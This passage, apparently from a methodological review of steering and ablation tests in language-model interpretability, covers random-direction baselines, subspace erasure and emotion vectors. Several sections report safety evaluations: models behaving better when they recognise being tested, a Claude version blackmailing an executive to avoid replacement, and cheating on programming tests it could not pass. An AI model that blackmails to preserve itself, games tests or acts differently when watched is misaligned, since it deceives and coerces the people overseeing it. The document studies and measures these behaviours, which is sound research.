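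The variance along a direction can also show when ablating it removes too little to be informative. A probe trained on standardised features may put a large weight on a coordinate that barely changes, so after conversion to the original units, the activations may vary very little along the probe's direction. In one pretrained model, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the variance is less than three times that of a random direction.

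### SteerCheck's three kinds of random direction

Luo and colleagues applied KL matching to a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The vector was the difference in means between paired answers at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, an open model. In each pair, the positive answer began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". They measured the vector's effect on 128 test items as the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers.

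They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three kinds:

- isotropic directions, drawn uniformly;
- PCA directions, which are random mixtures of the eight strongest principal components of the activations;
- sign-randomised directions, which average the real vector's pair differences with random signs, as Noël did for probe scores.

Luo and colleagues set the strength of each of the 960 directions, and of the real vector, so that the KL divergence over 16 tokens was between 0.09 and 0.11. They chose these strengths using only neutral prompts, so the choice could not favour any direction on the test items.

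They had also chosen their tests and a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance. After the Holm correction for three comparisons, a first run with 100 draws of each kind could not have produced a p-value below 3/101, or 0.030. Getting below 0.01 takes at least 300 draws of each kind, and with 320 the minimum is 3/321, or 0.0093.

The real vector raised the score by 4.23. The table compares this with the effects of the random directions and shows how closely those directions aligned with the real vector.

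| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | At least as strong as the real vector | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real vector had a larger average effect than every isotropic and PCA direction, but four sign-randomised directions had larger effects. It therefore failed the comparison with sign-randomised directions at the 0.01 threshold, although it would have passed at the more common 0.05.

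The plan also required the vector to work on nearly all items. The test compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, with the same statistic for the random directions. The vector's value was −1.50, so steering moved at least seven items the wrong way, and the vector failed against all three kinds of random direction. Some variation between items may be unavoidable. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that even vectors equally well aligned with a target can affect individual examples differently, because each example contains its own mix of other concepts.

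### Random signs keep part of the concept

The four sign-randomised directions that outperformed the real vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. They were nearly the same vector, so their strong effects are unsurprising.

To see how random signs can leave so much of the original direction, suppose that every pair difference is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an unrelated part of length 4 at right angles to it. The real vector averages 100 such differences. The shared part keeps its length, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 4/√100, or 0.4, so the average has a cosine of 0.99 with the shared vector.

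With random signs, the shared part mostly cancels too. Its typical length falls to 3/√100, or 0.3, but the unrelated part is still 0.4 long. Rescaling the result to a standard strength brings the shared part back up to 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the total length. Using more pairs doesn't lower this percentage, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

Luo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a diagnostic. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the real direction, scaled to length 1. Then

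A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between sign-randomised directions and the real one. In the example it is 3/5, or 0.6. For the sycophancy vector it was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. A can be calculated from the stored activations without running the model again.

They then simulated sign-randomised directions for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.979 and an average error of 0.075. The 21 combinations covered only two behaviours and two related series of Qwen models, so other constructions may retain less. The directions Noël built from Manek's more varied questions probably retained less.

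The p-value is still valid when A is high, provided that under the null hypothesis either member of each pair was equally likely to be the positive one. But as with Noël's own prompts, failing to beat near-copies of the real vector is weak evidence that the real vector lacks the concept. Luo and colleagues kept the original negative verdict and recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines next to the p-value. They did this analysis after seeing the results, by rebuilding all 960 directions from the saved random seed.

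Outperforming the sign-randomised directions would not have shown that the real vector represents sycophancy either. Every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so the difference between "Yes" and "No" points the same way in every pair. That difference alone could have made the real vector outperform the randomised ones.

### How the effect grows with alignment

The 960 directions also show how much alignment a vector needs to produce most of the effect. The table groups them by their cosine similarity with the real vector.

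| Average cosine with the real vector | Number of directions | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

Directions with no alignment still had more than a quarter of the effect. The small-perturbation formula can't explain this, because it gives v and −v opposite effects, so the effects of random directions should average zero. The effects of the isotropic directions averaged 1.12, which suggests that part of the change is a general response to perturbation in any direction.

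The rest depends on direction. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90 at the same KL divergence. But a cosine of only 0.30 with the real vector was enough to produce 73% of the effect, so the result doesn't show that the effect is specific to that vector. The groups also mix all three kinds of direction, which differ in more than alignment. The data cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

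Luo and colleagues also built vectors with a known cosine to the gradient g. Vectors with a cosine of 0.02 changed the score by 1.70, and those with a cosine of 0.20 changed it by 4.27, so ten times the alignment gave 2.5 times the effect. The strongest isotropic direction changed the score by 2.78, and a vector with a cosine of 0.07 can exceed that. The sycophancy vector's cosine was 0.15. Outperforming isotropic directions is therefore an easy test to pass, even when the dose is equal.

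### Could any vector have passed?

To check that the test was not too strict for any vector to pass, which would make a failure uninformative, Luo and colleagues ran the full set of comparisons on vectors that should have a clear effect. They used 512 items and 999 random directions of each kind. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed every comparison in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language, which they expected to separate less clearly, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

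These tests used a different kind of random sign, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. In the example above, such signs would cancel the shared vector completely, so the random-sign vectors may have been less similar to the French vectors than they were to the sycophancy vector in its test. None of the French vectors that passed still did so when a sensitivity analysis slightly relaxed the assumption of random signs (Γ = 1.10, which conventionally means that the odds of a positive sign can be as uneven as 1.1 to 1).

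The sycophancy result also transferred poorly. A vector rebuilt from new fact-checking data raised the score by 0.37 in Qwen, had no reliable effect in DeepSeek, and lowered the score by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. It did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the three models.

Luo and colleagues also tested for a confound that random directions can't detect. A vector meant to make the model correct mistaken users might simply make it contradict everyone, and it could still have a larger effect than any random direction. They wrote prompts about 64 facts, each with one version in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and tested the original vectors on two models with two scoring methods. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right by more than the tolerance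 set in advance, as a vector for contradiction would.

The one exception was Qwen with the first scoring method, but that result did not hold in free-form answers. When three people rated those answers, steering raised the share of correct facts told to mistaken users by 2 percentage points in Qwen, which is indistinguishable from zero. In DeepSeek, it raised the share by 17 points, with no detectable loss for users who were right.

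The paper ends with a six-step protocol:

1. Fix the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the target KL divergence in advance.
2. Choose the strength of every vector, real or random, from the neutral prompts alone.
3. Record each random direction's cosine with the real vector and plot its effect against it.
4. For directions built by the same recipe, report A and the distribution of cosines.
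5. Test separately whether the score changes, whether it changes more than with random directions, whether reversing the vector reverses the effect, and whether accuracy improves.
6. Before concluding that a vector doesn't work, use vectors of known alignment to find out how large an effect the test can detect.

Luo and colleagues require steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one. Because they calibrated the test of the average effect but not the test of the weakest items, they describe the sycophancy vector's overall failure as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector has no specific effect.

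### Control vectors in system cards

Developers use steering to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being evaluated. They suppress the model's representation of being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), concludes that recognising an evaluation influenced some of the model's behaviour. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing the relevant features made the model mention being tested much less often and sometimes increased misaligned behaviour.

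If steering against evaluation awareness makes a behaviour worse, the cause could be the loss of that awareness or the disturbance from steering itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a control for this. The evaluation vectors came from pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other ordinary use. The "random" control vectors came from pairs with a similar sentence structure but neutral content, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

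Suppressing the evaluation vectors modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. The share of such an increase that is specific to evaluation awareness depends on how much the train vector and its counterparts change the same scores.

Such controls are a stricter test than isotropic directions because, like the evaluation vectors, they come from differences between real activations, but they match the evaluation vectors less well in other respects. Anthropic scaled the vectors by their length and set the strength at about the highest level that kept garbled or otherwise unusual output negligible, so a control could still disturb the model more or less than an evaluation vector does. One evaluation vector was averaged over many prompts, which removes noise that a single pair retains.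 The card mentions "several" control vectors, and a small number limits the statistical evidence.

Neutral sentences also can't show why suppressing evaluation awareness has an effect, because both of Anthropic's explanations predict that the evaluation vectors will outperform the train vector. The first is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than its test results suggest. The second is that noticing a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real user.

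### Why ablating one direction proves little

Ablation seems to test more directly whether a model uses a concept, provided it removes the information about that concept. On that assumption, if ablating the probe's direction makes the model fail, the model apparently needed the information, and if nothing changes, it apparently did not.

Jiang gives a two-coordinate example of how the assumption can fail. Suppose a model stores the same binary value y twice, so that an activation is (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss.

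Ablating the first coordinate shows only whether the model relied on that copy of y. If later layers use it, the model fails although y is still available in the second coordinate. If they use the second, nothing changes, even if the model couldn't do the task without y.

The remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations and test whether it works. Jiang did this with 60 small models, training four copies of each of five architectures on each of three tasks. The models had to track whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), a running product of permutations, or how deeply brackets are nested. After he removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the models. On parity, the new probe for the Mamba architecture scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the ablation. New probes also recovered accuracy when he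 removed every direction that the original probe used.

The effect on the models varied widely, although the information remained in nearly all of them. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the Transformer's accuracy by nearly a third. On parity and permutations, Jiang reports losses of at most 4.9%. An appendix gives larger losses for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, so the contrast between tasks may be weaker than the main text suggests.

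### Erasing the whole subspace

To test whether the model depends on the information, researchers must first remove every copy of it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced such a test in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They erased a property from the activations with iterative nullspace projection, ran the rest of the model on the edited activations, and measured how its behaviour changed.

Erasing a property this way can take dozens of directions, and removing that many may damage the model whatever they contain. Jiang therefore compared each erased subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension. He measured the damage as

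relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

so 0 means no damage and 1 means that the model does no better than guessing.

In the small models, erasing the subspace for parity and permutations led to the opposite conclusion from ablating a single direction. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, erasing the subspace caused a relative loss of 0.78 to 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. The exception was Mamba on parity, where the relative loss averaged 0.46 across four copies and varied widely. In one copy, a new probe performed at chance after 23 directions were removed, yet the model solved the task as well as before. That model did not need parity to be linearly readable at that layer, though it may have used parity information encoded nonlinearly.

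The bracket task shows why the random comparison is necessary. The procedure removed 100 of the 128 directions, its limit, without bringing the probe down to chance. Removing random subspaces of that size caused losses of 0.31 to 0.64. The gap was clearer for the Transformer at 32 directions, where the procedure caused a loss of 0.83 and random removal caused a loss of 0.04.

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models with 768 dimensions, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. He allowed up to 256 directions.

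| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative loss, erased subspace | Relative loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, both models lost most of their ability, while random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%. On brackets, random subspaces did much more damage, especially in Pythia. Only 4 of the 16 models reached chance (0.5 for parity and 0.09 for brackets), so the erasure was incomplete, and a full erasure might do more damage. The results also varied a lot between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

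Some of the removed directions may have been unnecessary. Jiang removed an average of 66 to 100 from the small models. Parity has only two values, so by the LEACE theorem, projecting out a single direction, the difference between the two class means, would remove all linearly decodable information about parity from the data used to compute those means. The matching baseline, removing one random direction, does almost no damage.

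Removing a random subspace of the same dimension may be a much weaker intervention, because the erased subspace may contain much more of the activations' variance. A random subspace also rarely removes a signal completely. In the small Transformer, deleting about 96 of 128 dimensions at random barely affected parity, presumably because the remaining dimensions still held about a quarter of the signal's squared length. Ablating high-variance directions as well would show whether any subspace with similar variance does as much damage as the erased one.

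Random subspaces of equal dimension are also useful for comparing representations. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) uses them to judge how far two artificial languages share a subspace inside one model. Two unrelated 8-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 8/128 between their matched axes, so a typical cosine of 0.25 would not be evidence of a shared subspace.

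The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the one where ablation does the most damage. On brackets, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where ablation lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7 points, while the largest drop, 46 points, was at layer 19. In the small models, several layers tied for perfect probe accuracy, so the choice of "best layer" was arbitrary. Jiang broke such ties by taking the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum.

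### A language subspace that did not contain the language

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the refitting test on larger models and included the high-variance comparison. Earlier work had tried to improve multilingual reasoning by suppressing the subspace that represents the language of a prompt. Punglia et al. estimated such subspaces in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 7,500 maths problems in eleven languages. They then projected the subspaces out of the activations for 250 other problems and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language.

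The table shows the results for a 10-dimensional subspace built from the average activation for each language. The first three numeric columns show the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal, and the last shows the accuracy of a probe retrained after it. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

| Model | Old probe, language subspace removed | Old probe, high-variance subspace removed | Old probe, random subspace removed | Retrained probe, language subspace removed |
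|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 34% | 29% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the high-variance directions, which Punglia and colleagues found by PCA without any language labels, disrupted the old probe about as much as removing the language subspace did. Comparison with random subspaces alone would make the language subspace look highly specific in three of the models. The retrained probe stayed above 99.7% in every setting they tried, including one that removed 100 dimensions.

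This is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which covers only the data used to fit the edit. The probe used other problems, where the language means evidently still differed.

The edits also changed the language of some of the models' answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most successful edit raised accuracy on the maths problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. An edit with a single dimension scored 64.2% on this stricter measure, slightly better than no edit, but Punglia and colleagues selected it on the same problems they used to evaluate it.

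As another control, they left the activations alone and changed only the language of the worked examples and answer cue in the prompt. With Chinese examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions in nine other languages rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the language of the question fell by 95 points. So the gain from editing activations could come from the model switching to a language it does maths better in.

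## Emotion vectors as a worked case

Published studies usually combine several of these safeguards. For example, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cleaned them by centring and projection. They concluded that the vectors influence the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves, but they stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

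### From stories to vectors

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. With 171 emotions, 100 topics and 12 stories per combination, this gives 205,200 stories.
2. Run the model on each story and average its activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
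3. Average the results for each emotion and subtract the mean across all emotions.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and find the top principal components that together explain 50% of the variance in its activations.
5. Project those components out of every emotion vector.

The first step protects against topic confounds by using the same 100 topics equally often for every emotion, so topic averages cancel in step 3. But anything that accompanies an emotion on every topic remains in its vector. The prompt asked for emotion to be shown through body language and physical sensations, and the stories reuse the same signs. Two of the five published examples for "surprised" contain the phrase "jaw went slack", so the vector for surprise may partly represent that physical description.

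Centring guarantees that some cosines will be negative, so the negative cosine between joy and sadness is weaker evidence than it looks. The closeness of fear to anxiety, and of sadness to grief, is more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this geometry as a sanity check and expect that a simple embedding model might show a similar pattern.

They added the projection because confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the scores. They report that it smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, and that their qualitative findings also hold for the unprojected vectors. The smoothing makes sense because the projected vectors exclude the axes along which neutral text varies most. But qualitative agreement doesn't show how much any particular number would change without the projection.

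### What the vectors respond to

In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the prompt differ by a single digit, which makes the dose either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The "terrified" score shows no clear difference between the two in early layers, but in later layers it is higher for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose. Topic, format and length can't explain this because they are the same in both prompts. The vector could still represent danger in general instead of fear.

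A larger test compared the vectors with the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from explaining science to planning a terrorist attack. They then gave each activity an Elo rating based on its wins and losses. The ratings correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" score and −0.74 with the "hostile" score.

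The activities are clustered into eight categories of eight, including helpful, neutral and unsafe ones. We can use the study's table of ratings and scores to check how much of the correlation comes from differences between categories. Subtracting each category's mean from both the ratings and the scores weakens the correlation to 0.35 for "blissful" and −0.44 for "hostile". For "blissful", most of the remaining correlation comes from the social category, where the model prefers being thanked to being criticised. This adjustment is probably too strict, because it also removes differences in pleasantness between categories, which are part of what the vectors should capture. Still, about four-fifths of the covariance between "blissful" and preference comes from differences between categories.

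In the same table, a score of zero does not mean "neutral", since all eight neutral activities, such as converting units, have positive "blissful" scores and negative "hostile" ones. Working on something "genuinely boring" has one of the eight highest "blissful" scores. The word "genuinely" may contribute, since the five activities that contain it average 0.023 on "blissful" and the other 59 average 0.005, but some of those five are pleasant anyway.

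Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not while it read the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's score had predicted preferences.

These 35 results are not independent confirmations, because a single pleasantness direction could produce most of the pattern. The correlation between an emotion vector's score and the model's preferences tends to be higher for emotions that Claude rates as more pleasant (a correlation of 0.76 across the emotions).

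The steering was also strong, at half the average length of the activations. An appendix reports how the model described defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering. At a strength of 0.3, it called the activity delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The ratings may have risen partly because the model lost track of what the activity was.

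### Blackmail and cheating without random vectors

The best-known results come from a test in which the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' typical length raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%.

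The same two vectors changed how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks whose tests it could not pass legitimately. As the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1, cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. Over the same range for the "calm" vector, cheating fell from about 65% to 10%.

The sections on preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery report no random-vector baseline, but other comparisons give some evidence that the effects don't just come from a general disturbance to the model. Such a disturbance would not easily explain why a vector and its reverse have opposite effects. Adding the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the blackmail rate, so adding an emotion vector doesn't automatically raise it.

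Sofroniew and colleagues also built what they call emotion deflection vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, using the same centring and projection. Steering with these vectors had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail. Although they were built for a different purpose, they are the closest thing in the study to a control constructed by the same method.

The rises in blackmail are better evidence of a concept-specific effect than the falls, because the "happy", "sad" and "calm" vectors all reduced blackmail despite their different meanings. Testing several hundred random directions, matched by their effect on neutral prompts, would show how unusual a rise to 72% is. Without that comparison, the results support the claim that these vectors can change the behaviour but don't establish how specific the effect is to desperation or calm.

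The vectors may also depend on the stories used to build them. Sofroniew and colleagues built a second set from dialogues and compared the two sets on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. On average, scores from one set explained 66% of the variance in scores from the other. Agreement was much lower for "calm", one of the two vectors behind the main blackmail result, and "loving", one of the vectors that made the model more flattering. Repeating the steering with the dialogue versions would test whether those results depend on how the vectors were built.

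### Checks that changed the interpretation

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a speaker might have without expressing it. They trained a logistic regression probe to recognise 15 emotions in five kinds of generated dialogue. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on a large set of natural documents, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it may have learned quirks of the generated data. The held-out dialogues could not reveal this because they came from the same generator and shared those quirks.

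The "anger deflection" vector responded when the model calmly answered insults, but also weakly to calm and neutral prompts. In a residual-projection test, Sofroniew and colleagues projected out of the deflection vectors the principal components that account for 99% of the variance among the story-based emotion vectors. The response to calm and neutral prompts disappeared, while the response to insults remained. The deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length, so what remained was not mostly magnified noise. They still responded to some strongly positive prompts, which may indicate another confound.

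### What projection did in open models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the vector extraction on Gemma-2-27b, a model without assistant training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 205,200 stories to the same design, and the components to remove came from 500 new neutral dialogues.

The projection removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors. If every vector lost that share of its squared length, each cleaned vector would have a cosine similarity of √0.82, or about 0.91, with its raw version. A change of that size could easily leave the broad geometry intact, which is what Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Claude.

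Token embeddings, taken before any layer has processed the text, provide another baseline for finding where that geometry comes from. Human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is had a correlation of 0.72 with the vectors' first principal component at layer 31, but the correlation was already 0.48 in the embeddings. Much of the pleasantness axis is therefore present in the choice of words. For arousal, or intensity, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31, so the layers contributed more.

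Even after cleaning, at least 52% of the vectors scored highest in natural documents on a token that does not express a concept by itself. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. This matters because Sofroniew and colleagues partly validated their vectors by looking at the passages that activated them most. But a peak on an unlikely token is not always an error. Hollowell cites earlier evidence that models gather sentiment information at punctuation and names.

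The projection had a much larger effect in two small Qwen2.5 models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a dataset of labelled online comments, and removed components computed from 12,810 neutral comments. Averaged over all layers and emotions, the AUROC for recognising an emotion rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one.

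The likely reason is that, at the layers chosen for later tests, one component explained more than 99% of the variance in neutral text (99.74% in the smaller model). If an emotion vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with that component, the component adds 0.1² × 99.74%, or about 1% of the total variance, to the variance of the vector's score. All other directions together account for only 0.26%, so the score mostly follows a component that has little to do with emotion.

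Whether steering beat random directions also depended on the projection. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of the four pleasant ones to get a valence direction, which should run from unpleasant to pleasant. They added it at 5% of each activation's length and measured the change in the model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative". SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and TweetEval consists of tweets.

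| Model and dataset | Raw valence | Cleaned valence | Strongest of 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SST-2 | 0.342 | 1.208 | 0.473 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TweetEval | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.187 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TweetEval | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.590 |

In every case, at least one random direction had a larger effect than the raw vector, and none had a larger effect than the cleaned vector. On the tweets, cleaning also raised the cosine similarity between the valence direction and a label-trained sentiment direction from 0.076 to 0.717 in the smaller model and from 0.166 to 0.664 in the larger one. The raw and cleaned vectors had the same length when added, but the raw vector had a much smaller component along the sentiment direction.

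Khan and colleagues warn that the projection may also discard information about sentiment. When they trained a classifier to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores, cleaning the vectors lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Cleaning didn't help there, probably because a trained classifier can combine the eight scores so that their shared noise cancels.

For ablation, the choice of baseline mattered more than the projection. Removing the seven-dimensional space spanned by the raw emotion vectors lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, while removing random spaces of the same dimension lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5 points. But removing the emotion space changed the activations far more, by 4.66% and 8.10% of their squared length, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random spaces.

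Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion component, so that the activations changed by the same amount as under random removal. The extra loss over random removal shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for eight comparisons. Matching the size of the change meant removing only about 41% and 21% of the emotion component, so the test doesn't show how full removal would compare with a random change of the same size. The emotion spaces also contain 41% to 67% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, so ordinary sentiment could explain the effect.

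### The word list

Most of the 171 words name unpleasant emotions. When Sofroniew and colleagues grouped their vectors into ten clusters, "fear and overwhelm" had 41 members, "despair and shame" 32 and "hostile anger" 25. The four clearly pleasant clusters had only 46 in total. Step 3 therefore probably subtracts a mean that is shifted toward distress, which is an example of the biased grand mean described earlier.

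This affects the steering results as well as the geometry. The "calm" vector is the mean activation for calm stories minus the mean for the whole list. Subtracting it from an activation pushes the model away from calm and toward the average emotion on the list, which is unpleasant. The transcripts from these trials read like panic, and in them the model writes in capitals that it faced blackmail or death. Centring "calm" on neutral stories instead would show how much of the rise in blackmail comes from losing calm and how much from adding distress.

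The list of emotion words can also change the principal components, because near-synonyms such as "scared", "frightened" and "terrified" give fear more weight. Hollowell found that the correlation with arousal held only with the full list and in late layers, and so did not count arousal as replicated. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by using four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions with equal weight, but eight emotions give much less detail.

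### Neutral text and the 50% rule

Neutral text can reveal only confounds that vary within it. The dialogues in the Anthropic study include programming, factual questions and practical advice, so their main components probably reflect differences between such tasks. Removing those differences is useful if the vector will score conversations. But the dialogues contain no narration or descriptions of slack jaws, so their components are unlikely to capture the storytelling habits in the emotion vectors. Yong and colleagues paired emotional and neutral responses to the same scenario, which cancels the scenario's effect directly.

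The size of the neutral set also matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B using nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Because PCA subtracts the mean, 40 averaged activations can yield at most 39 components, and with so few examples some of these may reflect the particular stories. The main results use only the projected vectors, so they don't show what the projection changed.

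The formula that van der Ben and colleagues give also does not subtract the mean across emotions, so the vectors may still contain the shared offset. This does not affect their main analysis, because PCA subtracts that mean anyway, but it would matter to anyone who used the vectors for steering.

The number of components the 50% rule removes depends on the model. In the two Qwen models it removes one, and any cut-off from 30% to 70% would do the same at the chosen layers. In a model whose variance is spread over more directions, the rule would remove many components and might remove more of the emotion too. Khan and colleagues did not test whether a different cut-off would have led them to choose other layers.

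### Stories written by a model

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether it matters which model wrote the stories by running both models on a set written by Apertus and a set written by Gemma. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer between the first two principal components and human ratings.

| Model | Stories by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
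| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Switching which model wrote the stories changed the valence correlation by only 0.04 but roughly doubled, or more than doubled, the arousal correlation. Both models showed the same pattern, so it can't come from each model having an advantage on its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity.

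The arousal correlations for the Apertus stories, 0.17 and 0.21, may be noise. With 171 emotions, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the best of 30 to 40 independent layers would typically reach 0.18 or 0.19. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers this expected maximum somewhat, but the two correlations are still weak evidence of an arousal axis.

Hollowell kept Claude as the storyteller so that only the model under study changed. This makes the results for Gemma and Claude easier to compare, but both sets of vectors still reflect Claude's way of writing about emotion.
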